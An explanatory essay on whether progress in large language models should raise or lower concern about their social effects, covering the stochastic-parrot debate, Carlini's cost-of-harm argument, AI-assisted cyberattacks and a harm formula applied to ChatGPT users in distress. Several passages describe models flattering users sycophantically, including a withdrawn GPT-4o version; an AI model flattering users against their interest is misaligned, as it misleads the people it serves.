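# Whether rapid progress in large language models should raise or lower concern about their social effects

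## What the dispute is about

Large language models, the computer programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, have become much more capable within a few years. People who follow the field disagree about whether this progress is a reason to worry more or less about the models' effects on people and societies. On reading that a model has solved a hard problem in mathematics, for example, one person may think of lost jobs and manipulated voters, while another expects that such a model will at least stop giving bad medical advice.

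Both sides reason from the capability of language models to their social effects, but they disagree about the steps in between. Capability means what a model can do when someone tests it, such as solve problems, write software or hold a long conversation. Social effects are the changes in people's work, politics, mental health and thinking that follow from the use of language models.

The dispute is about the social effects of models that are in everyday use and do more or less what their makers sell them to do. It leaves aside the better-known worry that a machine might pursue its own goals and take control away from people. The effects would matter even if that never happened. Salvaggio (2026) also separates the two worries in *Things I Read About AI in 2026*. The essay's subtitle mentions "rogue AI that wasn't", but Salvaggio is still alarmed and sees AI as a tool for consolidating power.

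### How developers build and test a language model

A language model predicts text, and its training has two stages, which Melanie Mitchell, a scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, describes in *Jagged Intelligence* (The Yale Review, June 2026). In the first, the model receives a piece of text with the last word missing and assigns a probability to every word in its vocabulary. After "The professor gave the student a lower grade than he", a good model rates "deserved" as likely and "grapes" as very unlikely. A separate program then compares the prediction with the real next word and adjusts the model's parameters, the strengths of the connections inside it, so that the real word would score higher next time. Developers repeat this over web pages, books, video transcripts and whatever else they can get. "Large" refers to the number of parameters. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had about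 175 billion.

A model that has only learned from text can continue a passage but makes a poor assistant. Further training, called post-training, shapes how it behaves towards users. The developer gives it example conversations and instructions, and pays people to compare several replies to the same message and pick the best one. Their choices then guide further training. This process teaches a chatbot to refuse dangerous requests and to sound friendly and encouraging. It is also one possible source of sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user even when doing so is misleading or against the user's interest, because people often prefer the reply that takes their side. Post-training also improves capabilities such as coding and mathematics, but two models with the same mathematics score can treat an upset user very differently, depending on what their developers rewarded.

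Developers measure capability mostly with benchmarks, which are fixed collections of test questions. GSM-8K has more than eight thousand primary-school word problems, and FrontierMath has hundreds of problems up to research level. Mitchell lists several ways a score can overstate a model's ability. The training text may already contain the questions. GPT-4, for example, did very well on programming problems from before 2021, when its training data ended, and much worse on later ones. A system can also be right for the wrong reason. In 2018 an image classifier treated a ruler in a photograph of a skin lesion as a sign of cancer. And an accuracy figure doesn't show how easily small changes to a question can cause errors. In 2025, researchers at Apple reported that every model they tested did substantially worse when they added irrelevant remarks to simple sums, such as a note that five of the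 kiwis someone picked on Sunday were smaller than average.

Those models are old now, but their unevenness, which people in the field call "jagged" intelligence, is a large part of why Mitchell distrusts using test scores to predict how models will perform outside the test. In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (August 2026), she argued that adequate methods for measuring machine cognition are still missing. Predicting social effects from test scores is harder still, since neither GSM-8K nor FrontierMath involves a frightened or lonely user.

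### The pace of progress and the number of users

In 2020 the linguist Emily Bender and Alexander Koller published "Climbing towards NLU", a paper on whether language models could understand language. A commenter under *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, recalls the paper claiming that no pure language model could correctly complete "Three plus five equals". By June 2026 Mitchell, who is no enthusiast, could list among the models' achievements gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad and help with long-standing problems in mathematics and biology. In September 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, introduced agents, models that carry out work by themselves over a stretch of time. OpenAI wrote in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) that they can "take on ongoing responsibilities". Some insiders expect progress to get even faster. Thompson (2026)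 reports in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gives a 60 percent chance that AI will be building better versions of itself by 2028.

Headlines about "AI progress" lump different technologies together, but a success in protein folding is not evidence about chatbots. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, points out that the term "AI" covers programs that work out the shape of a protein, play chess or transcribe speech, as well as those that write text.

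Use has grown along with capability. OpenAI had 900 million weekly users in late February 2026. In August, CTV News reported that the company had more than a billion active users and more than two million businesses. By September 29, OpenAI was reporting 1.2 billion weekly users. Google's Gemini app passed 1 billion monthly users in October, up 350 million in a year, according to *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026). Traffic through the interface that lets other companies' software call Google's models rose 40 percent in three months, to nearly 32 billion tokens a minute (a token is a word or part of one). Google's cloud revenue more than doubled in a year, to 30.7 billion dollars for the quarter to September, and Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026) attributes the growth to business demand for AI.

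Adding these counts together would not give the total number of users, because one is weekly, the other is monthly, and many people use both products. Social effects also depend on exposure, which is the number of people who use a model multiplied by how much each of them uses it, so a head count is an incomplete measure. OpenAI said in August that as people gain confidence in the technology, "they use it more deeply". If so, both factors are rising, though OpenAI has a commercial interest in saying this.

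### Which effects, and how to count them

Social upheaval is the broadest of the effects at issue. It includes lost or changed jobs and the political effects of machines that can argue with millions of people at once. How disruptive these changes are depends largely on the adoption lag, the time between a model being able to do something and people or organisations using it for that. A long lag gives workers and lawmakers time to adjust.

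Another concern is users' mental health. Mitchell notes that people use chatbots as companions, therapists and even romantic partners, roles that libraries don't have. In some real conversations, a user's false beliefs have grown while the chatbot went along with them. Delusion-linked behaviour means chatbot replies of the kinds found in those conversations, such as endorsing the false belief.

Another concern is the effect on people's thinking. Cognitive offloading means handing a mental task to a tool instead of doing it oneself. Most of it, such as writing a shopping list, is harmless. It becomes harmful when it leads to deskilling, the loss of an ability through lack of practice after a tool takes over the task.

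To compare a strong model with a weak one, it helps to have a way of adding up the damage. The failure rate is the share of conversations or tasks in which a model behaves in a way that can harm the user or others. Total harm is then

total harm = exposure × failure rate × average severity of a failure.

A gain in capability can change how much people use the models, how often the models fail, and how severe the failures are, not necessarily in the same direction. OpenAI's weekly users grew by about a third between late February and late September 2026, if the two counts cover the same products. If each person used the models as much as before, the failure rate times the severity would have had to drop by a quarter in those seven months for total harm to hold steady.

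The formula leaves out harms that occur because a model works well, which a lower failure rate does not reduce. For example, a student can lose the ability to write an essay by relying on a model that never makes a mistake, and an employer can replace a translator because the model translates well.

Evidence on these questions is hard to get because researchers cannot randomly assign half a country's population to go without chatbots for ten years. They can run short trials, and occasionally an event such as the sudden replacement of one model by another creates a natural experiment, which lets them compare groups almost as they would in a trial.

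### Four positions

Thompson (2026), in *The Doomsday Scenario for AI and Jobs*, describes a public debate split between people who dismiss AI as "billionaire-hyped vaporware" and people who think it is a year away from automating all office work or destroying the world. In that debate, how worried people are depends almost entirely on how capable they think the models are. But people can easily agree about the models' capabilities and disagree about how much to worry, and at least four positions are possible.

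One is that models are weak and do harm by failing. They invent facts and repeat prejudices, and people trust them anyway.

Others find the models alarming because they consider them powerful. Thompson describes one version of this view, in which self-improving AI outpaces the economy, the law and government. The security researcher Nicholas Carlini, quoted by Willison in *Career Update*, expects transformative advances that will put everyone at risk unless protective work speeds up.

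One could also think that models are strong and therefore safer to use, because a better model makes fewer harmful mistakes and detects sooner when a user is in trouble. This claim is narrower than the industry's general optimism. OpenAI's hope for "a new renaissance of creativity and discovery" is about benefits, and a technology can bring large benefits and large harms together.

Finally, some people think that what language models can do matters less than how institutions adopt them. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take a calm view, regarding AI as a "normal technology" like electricity and the car. Ray and Guest (2026) write more angrily in *Contra Literacy-Laundering*, complaining that critics of language models have split into those who dismiss the models and those who revise their criticism at each improvement. They think both groups miss the real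 issue, which is "what kind of working is happening and at whose cost".

### What became of the stochastic parrot

News of progress most challenges the view that models are weak and cause harm by failing. Quanta Magazine (2025) traces the dispute behind this view to 2020, when models were matching and passing human scores on language benchmarks and researchers argued over what the scores meant. The best-known statement of the view is *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, published in March 2021. In it, Bender, Gebru and colleagues described the growth of models from BERT, with 340 million parameters in 2019, to Switch-C, with nearly 1.6 trillion, and asked whether language models could be too big.

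Part of Bender and colleagues' answer was that language models have no access to meaning. A language pairs forms, such as written words, with meanings, but the training text contains only the forms. They argued that a model therefore has no intention to communicate and no model of the world, and produces text using only probabilities about which words go together. They called such a model a "stochastic parrot", where "stochastic" means random. They concluded that language models succeed only at tasks that can be done by manipulating linguistic form, and that high benchmark scores owed much to accidental clues in the tests.

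Later progress showed that the argument failed as a guide to what the models would be able to do. If olympiad mathematics counts as manipulating form, then knowing that a model only manipulates form no longer helps us judge its limits. Whether models understand anything is still disputed. Mitchell contrasts Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who thinks that predicting words well requires learning about the world, with the neural-network pioneer Yann LeCun, who wrote in 2022 that training on language alone would never get close to human intelligence. The programmer who writes as antirez claims that "almost everybody" finally dropped the parrot label in 2025. That goes a bit far, since Ray and Guest were defending a more precise version of it in 2026. A defender could also reply that a chatbot after post-training is no longer the pure text predictor of the original argument. That may be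 true, but then the argument doesn't apply to the systems people use.

Much of the rest of the paper is about people, and progress in the models has weakened it far less. Bender and colleagues argued that readers look for a mind and an intention behind any fluent text, and so trust text that nobody is accountable for. In one of their examples, a Palestinian man posted "good morning" in Arabic on Facebook, whose translation software rendered it as "hurt them" in English and "attack them" in Hebrew, and Israeli police arrested him. They worried that smoother output over longer passages would remove the clues that alert readers to such errors. They also warned of prejudice absorbed from the training text, cheap propaganda for extremist recruiters, and personal data that attackers could extract more easily from larger models. Post-training now suppresses some of the abusive text, but more capable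 models are more useful to propagandists.

DAIR's *Stochastic Parrots Day*, a 2023 page from the research institute that Timnit Gebru founded, states that many of these harms had already occurred. Its examples are exploited workers who filter hateful content and an engineer who claimed that chatbots were sentient. The institute is assessing its own founder's work, and two examples don't show how common the harms are. The engineer's case is still informative because fluent text persuaded someone with technical training.

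Critics of the parrot argument tend not to attack this half of the paper. Gyges, in *Polly Wants a Better Argument*, considers the claim about meaning either irrelevant or wrong in every detail, but thinks the rest raises many valid concerns and should have been a separate paper. *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* sorts the parrot arguments into living and dead, and rates the one about accountability and social role "Caged and Unkillable". Bender and colleagues had argued that synthetic text enters conversations with no person or organisation accountable for it. Making a model more capable doesn't change that, because courts, companies and employers decide who answers for a chatbot's words. The most durable part of the case against weak models was therefore an argument about institutions.

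## The arguments for alarm and for reassurance

People who have grown more worried as the models have improved mostly reason in the same way, although few of them write out the steps:

1. A technology's effects on society grow with what it can do and how cheaply it can do it.
2. Language models have become far more capable and far cheaper within a few years.
3. Laws, institutions, technical defences and people's habits adapt more slowly.
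4. So concern about the models' social effects should rise.

The first two premises don't justify the conclusion by themselves, because they apply to good effects as much as to bad ones. Someone could accept both and expect the effects to be very good. The conclusion depends on the third premise because, if protections lag behind, harms arrive before anyone is ready for them, whereas a cure does no harm by arriving early.

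### Nicholas Carlini's change of mind

Carlini (2025) sets out a detailed version of this argument in *Machines of Ruthless Efficiency*, an essay he wrote in March 2025, in the week between leaving Google and starting at Anthropic. He is excited about what the models can do and describes this technical optimism as "exactly inversely correlated" with his optimism about society.

Carlini used to be unworried. In 2019 he represented Google at a dinner OpenAI held in San Francisco to discuss the implications of its new language model, GPT-2. He intended to argue that OpenAI's caution was unreasonable. By his account he was right, because GPT-2 never harmed anyone, but he now thinks he was right "for the wrong reasons". GPT-2 was harmless only because it was not capable enough to do damage, and he had taken that as a reason to dismiss worries about the technology in general. The guests who worried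 about later models had the better argument.

Carlini thinks many harms are rare because human labour is expensive and because people sometimes refuse to take part. For example, most phishing messages, which try to trick people into handing over money or passwords, are crude and fool few people. A convincing one that seems to come from the victim's boss or bank can take hours or days of research, so attackers save these for valuable targets. A language model can do the research for a tiny fraction of the cost, and Carlini estimated that the price of using models had fallen a hundredfold in three years.

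Surveillance has also become cheaper. In 1900 a government needed a team of trained people to follow one dissident. By the 1950s one person could listen to many telephone lines, and by the 2000s one person at a desk could track almost anyone. But someone still had to go through the material, and that person might decide the work was wrong and refuse to do it or tell a newspaper. If a language model does the reading, the government saves the wages and also removes a person who could refuse or expose the work.

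Each harm becomes possible at a different level of capability. Carlini judged the levels as follows in March 2025:

| Harm | Models it would take |
|---|---|
| Phishing and other attacks on a large scale | Not much better than those of the time |
| Mass surveillance | Probably a little better |
| Mass unemployment | Quite a bit better |
| Catastrophic acts by one person, or machines that push humans aside | A lot better |

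Because of this ordering, people who disagree about the future of the technology can still agree that if models get much better, things could go very badly. Carlini was asking readers to accept little more than that. Four days earlier, in *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"* (Carlini, 2025), he had written that he wouldn't be surprised if models surpassed human experts at most economically useful mental work within three to five years, or if they merely got cheaper and somewhat better. The mathematical results of 2026 have made the slower path less likely, and so have moved the world further down his list.

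Carlini supports the third premise less well than the other two. He writes that political and social change is harder than technical change, and imagines courts still debating who is liable for AI-assisted attacks while the technology moves on. Yet in his own account of the history of surveillance, Congress and the courts did restrict wiretapping after its use had got out of control. So protections do come, but it is hard to predict how much damage will happen first.

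### Cheap attacks, predicted and observed

Large-scale attacks require the least capability of the harms in the table, so they should have appeared first. Carlini expected attackers to do damage by making ordinary methods cheap, without superhuman skill.

On November 24, 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted cyberattacks since September. According to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, the agency found nothing new in the weaknesses attackers exploited. The attacks had become faster, more persistent and cheaper, largely because attackers could combine widely available software with cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models.

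That is close to what Carlini had predicted twenty months earlier, though his main example was phishing and the agency was describing software agents that search organisations' systems for known weaknesses. Martin's report contains no count of attacks, so it's hard to tell how large the rise was or how much of it would have happened without AI.

The agency added that good security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. That is some reassurance, because nobody has to invent a new defence. The attacks are also easy to detect, at least for now. But the defences were available before the attacks, and many organisations hadn't adopted them. Richard Horne, the agency's chief executive, blamed weaknesses that organisations had long tolerated and that attackers can now find at scale. This is a modest example of the third premise. David Chismon, one of the agency's chief technology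 officers, expects attackers to gain more than defenders in the short term, because automated defences are not yet mature enough to rely on. By December the agency was using stronger language. The summary of NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) warns that progress in the leading models "changes the risk calculus for all organisations".

### Are the unworried in denial?

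Some writers worry more about people ignoring the whole subject than about any particular harm. The political scientist Yascha Mounk, who considers AI at least as important as the Industrial Revolution, describes three kinds of denial in *The Peculiar Persistence of the AI Denialists*.

Mounk rejects three arguments for playing down large language models. The first is that the models are incompetent. He thinks anyone who uses them can see that this is false, although he admits that they still invent quotations when he asks for one he half remembers. The second is that they are stochastic parrots. He replies that if a chatbot does in a moment what used to take skilled people weeks, the world will change however the chatbot does it. The third is that they will have little economic effect, because the promised productivity gains haven't appeared. He answers that the most far-reaching technologies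 pay off only after organisations have changed to use them. He writes that studies suggest AI matches the most skilled doctors at some diagnostic tasks, yet medical practice has changed little because the rules are strict and doctors have every incentive to avoid being replaced.

This is a case for taking AI seriously, but not for alarm. Mounk thinks AI could end material scarcity or cause mass misery, and his answers to the three groups don't help decide which is more likely.

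Two readers objected in the comments. One, a programmer who works with AI, defended the parrot label and pointed out that new jobs had always replaced old ones so far. The other agreed with Mounk about the "ostriches" but accused him of accepting the hype. This reader argued that the models have an unfixable flaw, the lack of any lasting representation of the world, and that companies investing trillions to earn billions will never make a profit. The claim about an unfixable flaw resembles earlier claims that progress has made outdated. The financial claim doesn't depend on it and could still prove right, although people could keep using models they had already downloaded if the companies that made them went bankrupt.

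The lawyer Richard Stevens objects to the word "denialist" in Mind Matters' *Heavens! Are You an AI Denialist?*, which criticises an essay similar to Mounk's by Louis Rosenberg, the head of an AI company. Stevens argues that denialism means rejecting established facts, which most critics of AI don't do, and that the label lets the accuser avoid answering them. Mounk does answer the critics, so the complaint applies less to his essay. But it is fair about his third group, because economists who expect a small effect are making a forecast, not rejecting an established fact.

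Dan Kagan-Kans made a similar charge against the American left in February 2026, in Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI*. He quotes four left-wing magazines that say chatbots merely predict words or rearrange old text. He thinks they mistake a description of how the technology works for proof that it is unimportant, which he compares to dismissing carbon dioxide because it makes up only 0.04 percent of the atmosphere. He also thinks the mistake is politically harmful, because people who consider AI fake wait for the bubble to burst instead of preparing for job losses or writing good rules. One of the magazines, n+1, predicted in autumn 2025 that the technology's improvement would stall, but within weeks three new models had made a large advance.

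The people who replied to Kagan-Kans disagree about what he got wrong. *Actually, the left is winning the AI debate* points to opinion polls, local campaigns against data centres and the actors' and screenwriters' strikes of 2023, and credits left-liberal criticism with much of the public's concern. In the survey reported in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact*, 17 percent of Americans expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next decade, and 42 percent expected a negative one. But majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans all thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, so the concern is not confined to the left. Public support also does not show that a theory about language models is correct.

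A later survey suggests that progress hasn't much changed how the public sees AI overall. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* reports that Americans' broader views of AI had stayed stable, while opposition to new data centres nearby had risen 12 points since February and March, to 61 percent.

Gita Jackson's reply in Aftermath, *The Left Doesn't Hate Technology, We Hate Being Exploited*, is more hostile. Jackson writes that leftists love high-speed rail and mRNA vaccines, and that they judge AI by who benefits, which so far is mainly the people making money from it. Jackson also insists that predicting the next word stays simple however many times a machine does it, and cites chatbots that miscount the letters in "strawberry". Such mistakes are weak evidence about systems that can win olympiad medals, but the argument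 about who benefits doesn't depend on them.

In *The Critics are Right*, Catherine Bracy mostly sides with Kagan-Kans. Her organisation, TechEquity, leads a coalition of more than forty left-leaning groups in California. She argues that it doesn't matter politically whether AI is as powerful as its makers claim, because it is already changing society. But people who have conceded that the technology is unimportant can't then offer the public a vision of life with it.

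### Better models make fewer mistakes

People who are not alarmed give several reasons, and "not dangerous" means something different in each. One is that better models make fewer mistakes. Here "not dangerous" means reliable, so progress itself makes the models safer.

Error rates do fall. Carlini (2025), in *Are large language models worth it?*, reports that the best score on a set of hard science questions rose from 55 to 92 percent in about a year, so the share of wrong answers fell from 45 to 8 percent. People who maintain free software have seen a similar change. In April 2026 Willison quoted Greg Kroah-Hartman, who works on the operating system Linux, as saying that the AI-written security reports he received had gone from obviously wrong to real and good within about a month. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the program curl, also gets less junk, but he now receives so many sound reports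 that he spends hours a day on them. He can't throw these away as he could the bad ones, because they describe flaws that need repair.

The Linux reports also complicate the case for alarm, because they show that a capability that looks purely dangerous in a forecast can also help defenders. In March 2025 Carlini took it as obvious that models able to find unknown flaws in the core of Linux could "cause mass havoc". Models can now find real flaws there, and in these cases the people who repair them learned of them first. The Linux project fixed more than a thousand vulnerabilities in one month, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026).

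Greater reliability worsens harms that depend on a model working well. Carlini gives the example of criminals who use a model to tailor blackmail to each victim.

A low failure rate can also hide serious harm. Carlini discusses parents who sued OpenAI after their 16-year-old son's suicide, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him. He thinks the model very likely refuses in most such conversations. But when millions of vulnerable people use a model, even a small fraction of bad replies can lead to deaths.

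### Intelligence brings no motive to harm

Another argument for reassurance is that an intelligent machine has no wish to hurt anyone. Yann LeCun told TIME, "There's no correlation between being intelligent and wanting to take over". He believes humans want to dominate because they evolved as a social species with hierarchies, whereas orangutans, which are not social, have no such desire. In 2019, LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador similarly argued in Scientific American's *Don’t Fear the Terminator* that AI never needed to evolve, so it never developed the survival instinct that leads to an impulse to dominate.

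This argument is a good answer to anyone who thinks intelligence automatically brings a desire for power. It's weaker against the fear of a machine that acts as if it wanted something. Carlini gives the example of Stockfish, a chess program that has no desires but still plays moves that help it win. Similarly, a system can pursue a goal at people's expense without having any instinct to do so.

The social effects of everyday models depend little on the machine's motives, because the people who use them have their own. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) forecasts that AI is unlikely to change attackers' goals fundamentally but highly likely to increase their speed, scale and efficiency. Other effects don't require ill will from anyone, as when an employer cuts staff to save money.

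Carlini even counts the lack of motive as a danger, since a machine with no feelings about its work won't object to it as a person might. He overstates this when he writes that a model will never refuse; post-training teaches models to turn down some requests. His better point is that a model has almost no information about who is asking, and often can't distinguish an honest request from a disguised one.

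LeCun's argument also does not depend on progress. If it is correct, it was equally correct about GPT-2. It can be a reason not to let gains in capability increase one particular fear, but it is not a reason to become less concerned.

### Earlier alarms proved exaggerated

Some writers also find reassurance in history. Issues & Insights (2026), an American opinion site, compares today's wariness of AI with the arrival of personal computers in the 1980s, which eliminated jobs in some areas at first and then raised employment overall. Carlini cites an 1863 letter to a newspaper, headed "Darwin Among the Machines", that warned that machines would one day rule the world and called for all of them to be destroyed. Life has improved enormously since then, largely because of machines, though Carlini asks readers not to make too much of the comparison.

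In this argument, "not dangerous" means that society recovers and ends up better off. That still allows a lot of damage on the way, including the lost jobs in the story about computers. Carlini writes that after earlier waves of automation, "People were fine, but many individuals were not." The best-known victims are the Luddites, English textile workers who smashed machines in the early nineteenth century and whose name now stands for foolish panic. The journalist Brian Merchant, who wrote a sympathetic history of them, disputes that reputation in a podcast interview, *A Luddite's Guide to the AI Economy* (Bateman and Merchant, 2026). He says they understood the machines and objected to how factory owners used them. The owners were ignoring laws that required a seven-year apprenticeship and set standards for the cloth.

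People also tend to forget the warnings that came true, because those no longer look like panics. Carlini mentions coal smoke and the spread of disinformation on social media before and during the Rohingya genocide in Myanmar. The chairman of a UN fact-finding mission found that social media had played a "determining role" in the genocide. Other warnings look exaggerated because people acted on them, as American lawmakers did with warnings about wiretapping. Forecasting from history would require counting the sound warnings as well as the mistaken ones, rather than relying on a few famous examples.

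Mounk accepts that new jobs have so far always replaced old ones, but he doubts that this will continue once machines outdo most people at most tasks, including physical ones. He compares today's confident economists to Malthus, whose theory of population explained history well up to his own day and failed badly afterwards. But Malthus predicted disaster, so the comparison also gives a reason to doubt alarming predictions.

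### The predicted harms have not arrived

People also point out that the predicted disasters have not happened when expected. When they call the models "not dangerous", they mean that the models have been harmless so far. This argument deserves some weight, because if the models keep improving and the harms keep failing to appear, people who predicted them should become less worried.

How much the absence of expected harms should lower concern depends on why they are absent. GPT-2 did no damage because it was weak, so its harmlessness was no evidence about stronger models. AI has changed medicine little because hospitals adopt it slowly. Slow adoption is also a large part of the case for seeing AI as a normal technology, but it doesn't make the eventual effect small.

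A harm can begin before anyone notices it. When Horne warned on November 3, 2026 of an "unprecedented rise" in cyber incidents, Martin reported that experts had not yet seen attackers exploit more vulnerabilities. Three weeks later, Horne's agency announced that AI-assisted attacks had been rising since September. The two statements may not be about the same thing, because the first concerned the flood of newly found flaws and the second attacks on familiar ones. Still, the lack of evidence in early November was not a good reason for reassurance, because AI-assisted attacks had already been rising for about two months.

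Specific forecasts are easier to check. In an earlier assessment, the NCSC expected skilled attackers to use AI to work at a larger scale by 2027, and thought fully automated advanced attacks unlikely by then. Events could prove either prediction wrong. By contrast, Carlini gave at least a 10 percent chance that US unemployment would pass 10 percent within five years unless somebody intervened. If unemployment stays low until 2030, that won't prove his forecast right or wrong.

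People also disagree about whether to wait for proof. The writer Freddie deBoer has argued that a really big change will be obvious without anyone shouting about it. The columnist he was answering accepts this in The New York Times' *The left need sharper AI politics*, but replies that the change might come as a flood, so people should think about it in advance. Both can be right about different harms. OpenAI withdrew a badly sycophantic version of its GPT-4o model after a single weekend, and waiting for evidence does relatively little harm when the remedy is that quick. Waiting is riskier when the remedy takes years, as retraining a workforce or passing a labour law does.

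### Can a model be both useless and dangerous?

Kagan-Kans accuses critics on the left of contradicting themselves. The writer Cory Doctorow claims that bosses are firing productive workers and replacing them with "janky AI". Emily Bender and Alex Hanna, in their book *The AI Con*, predict that AI won't replace your job but will make it much worse. Kagan-Kans calls the resulting picture "practically Cubist", in which managers try to replace people with something that isn't real and can't do their jobs.

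Managers decide whether a machine is good enough to replace a worker, and they may overestimate the machine or accept worse work at a fraction of the price. Merchant makes this point with the machines that the Luddites hated. Skilled workers knitted each stocking in one piece. The newer wide frame quickly produced pieces of cloth for less skilled workers to stitch together. These stockings fell apart at the seam, but they were cheap enough to drive out the craftsmen. Illustrators have told Merchant that they lost work on pictures for companies' internal use, where a result 60 or 70 percent as good is enough. He has heard from hundreds of workers, but many of them were answering his call for stories about AI killing their jobs, so their accounts can't show how common this is.

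Weak systems also do harm when people trust them too much. Carlini points out that a person given too hard a job will usually say so and then learn how to do it, whereas the models of early 2025 carried on and failed without warning. Landlords and employers were already using models to screen tenants and job applicants, who had no way to find out why a model had rejected them. Carlini thinks such errors could easily add up to a billion dollars of harm spread over a few hundred million people. Each person would lose only a few dollars, which is hardly worth complaining about.

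The person meant to catch the errors may also suffer. In *AI companies will fail. We can salvage something from the wreckage*, Gustafson summarises Doctorow's idea of the "reverse centaur", a worker who must check a machine's output at impossible speed and takes the blame when something goes wrong.

The critics' position is consistent, but those who expect lasting harm from a useless product have to explain why its buyers don't learn. Jon Bateman, who interviewed Merchant, suggests that if companies are only using AI as an excuse for layoffs and the technology then fails, the trend should end fairly quickly. In tenant screening, a plausible explanation is that the landlord saves money while the rejected tenant suffers from the mistake. That explanation is less convincing for a company that writes its own software with AI, since the company suffers when the software fails.

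Progress also affects the two complaints in opposite ways. As a model improves, a landlord who relies on it to screen applicants will turn away fewer good tenants, provided he doesn't start trusting it with harder decisions. But the same improvement brings an employer who wants to replace illustrators closer to doing so. A critic can worry about both wrongful rejections and lost jobs, but shouldn't assume that a better model makes both worse.

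## How a gain in capability changes total harm

A better screening program may wrong fewer tenants while a better image generator costs more illustrators their work. To judge whether things are getting worse overall, one has to add such effects up. The formula for total harm does this for harms that come from a model behaving badly. Since exposure is itself a product of two numbers, the full formula has four factors:

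H = N × u × p × s

H is total harm over a period such as a week. N is the number of users, u is the number of conversations per user in that period, p is the failure rate, and s is the average severity of a failure.

For small changes, the percentage changes in the four factors roughly add up to the percentage change in total harm. If the number of users grows by 4 percent, use per user grows by 2 percent, the failure rate falls by 5 percent and severity stays the same, total harm rises by about 1 percent. Large percentages don't add up like this. A doubling and a halving cancel out, for example, but +100 and −50 don't. Logarithms solve the problem:

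Δln H = Δln N + Δln u + Δln p + Δln s

Here Δ means "change in" and ln is the natural logarithm. A doubling now counts as +0.69 and a halving as −0.69.

### What capability does to each factor

Greater capability mostly raises the number of users, because people take up tools that work. The link is weaker for a single company. Although its models were improving, OpenAI missed its goal of a billion users by early 2026 because competition slowed its growth, according to American media reports relayed in AFP's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026), published by The Express Tribune. A person who switches from ChatGPT to Gemini doesn't change the worldwide number of users, so one company's count is a poor measure of the total.

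Use per user seems to be rising too. According to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026), people use ChatGPT more often and for a wider range of tasks over time. A Chinese news report, IT之家's *OpenAI 宣布其 AI 模型触达全球超 10 亿活跃用户和 200 万家企业* (2026), cites OpenAI as saying that users send about 50 percent more messages a day six weeks after signing up. Models have little time to improve in six weeks, so much of that increase is probably habit. Greater capability can also reduce use, since a good model may answer in one reply what used to take five.

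A gain in capability can raise or lower the failure rate. A more capable model has more knowledge and may detect sooner that a user is in trouble. But people also give it harder and more delicate tasks, and it may fail at those as often as its predecessor failed at easy ones. And if post-training rewards flattery, a more capable model can produce more skilful flattery.

As models become more capable, each error probably does more harm in many uses. An agent that misunderstands a request may delete files or send the wrong message to a customer, whereas a chatbot would give a bad answer. People also check a model less once it has been right many times, so the errors that remain do more damage. But a better model may catch its own mistake before anyone acts on it.

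### A worked example: users in distress

OpenAI has published enough figures to try the formula on one serious kind of harm. Its *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. About 0.07 percent show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15 percent show possible signs of unusually strong emotional attachment to the chatbot. These groups overlap. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so the first two shares amount to 1.2 million and 560,000 people, according to the Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress*.

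ChatGPT did not necessarily cause these people's distress, since any group of 800 million people will include many who are thinking about suicide. But the developer does control how the model replies to them. OpenAI estimated that an update to GPT-5 gave 65 percent fewer replies that fell short of the company's own standards in conversations about suicide and self-harm, compared with the version from August 15, 2025. The reduction was also 65 percent for other severe mental health problems, and about 80 percent for emotional reliance.

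By September 2026 OpenAI had 1.2 billion weekly users, one and a half times as many. If the share of users with signs of suicidal planning stayed at 0.15 percent, their number rose from 1.2 million to 1.8 million a week. Multiplying the growth in users by the remaining failure rate gives

1.5 × 0.35 = 0.525,

so the number of poor replies to such users fell by about 47 percent. In logarithms, +0.41 and −1.05 add up to −0.64. To cancel the improvement completely, exposure would have had to grow by a factor of 1 ÷ 0.35, or about 2.9. With use per user unchanged, that means about 2.3 billion weekly users.

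OpenAI published how much the model's failure rate fell in ordinary conversations of this kind, but not the rate itself. If the August model had failed a hypothetical 10 percent of these users, that would have been 120,000 people a week among 800 million users. After the drop, it would be 63,000 people a week among 1.2 billion users.

The result rests on several assumptions:

- The share of users in distress is the same in 2026 as in 2025. OpenAI warned that its estimates could change materially as its methods and its users changed. Such conversations are so rare that its detection system has to accept false alarms in order to find enough of them.
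- The two user counts cover the same products. In September 2026 OpenAI referred to its "collective" weekly users, which may include people who don't use ChatGPT.
- Each person uses the chatbot as much as before.
- The models of late 2026 fail as rarely as the one from October 2025, which OpenAI has since replaced. Independent tests of newer models bear on this.
- The remaining failures are as severe on average as the old ones. A reply that leaves out a helpline and one that encourages a suicidal person both fall short of the standard. If the update removed mostly minor lapses, harm fell by less than 47 percent.

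The size of the cut also depends on the measure. Clinicians who compared answers for OpenAI in difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm found 52 percent fewer undesired answers from the new model than from the older GPT-4o. In OpenAI's automated test of similar conversations, the share of acceptable replies rose from 77 to 91 percent, so failures fell from 23 to 9 percent. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports a narrower test of whether the model produces forbidden content when a user expresses an intent to self-harm, in which the pass rate rose from 87.4 to 93.3 percent.

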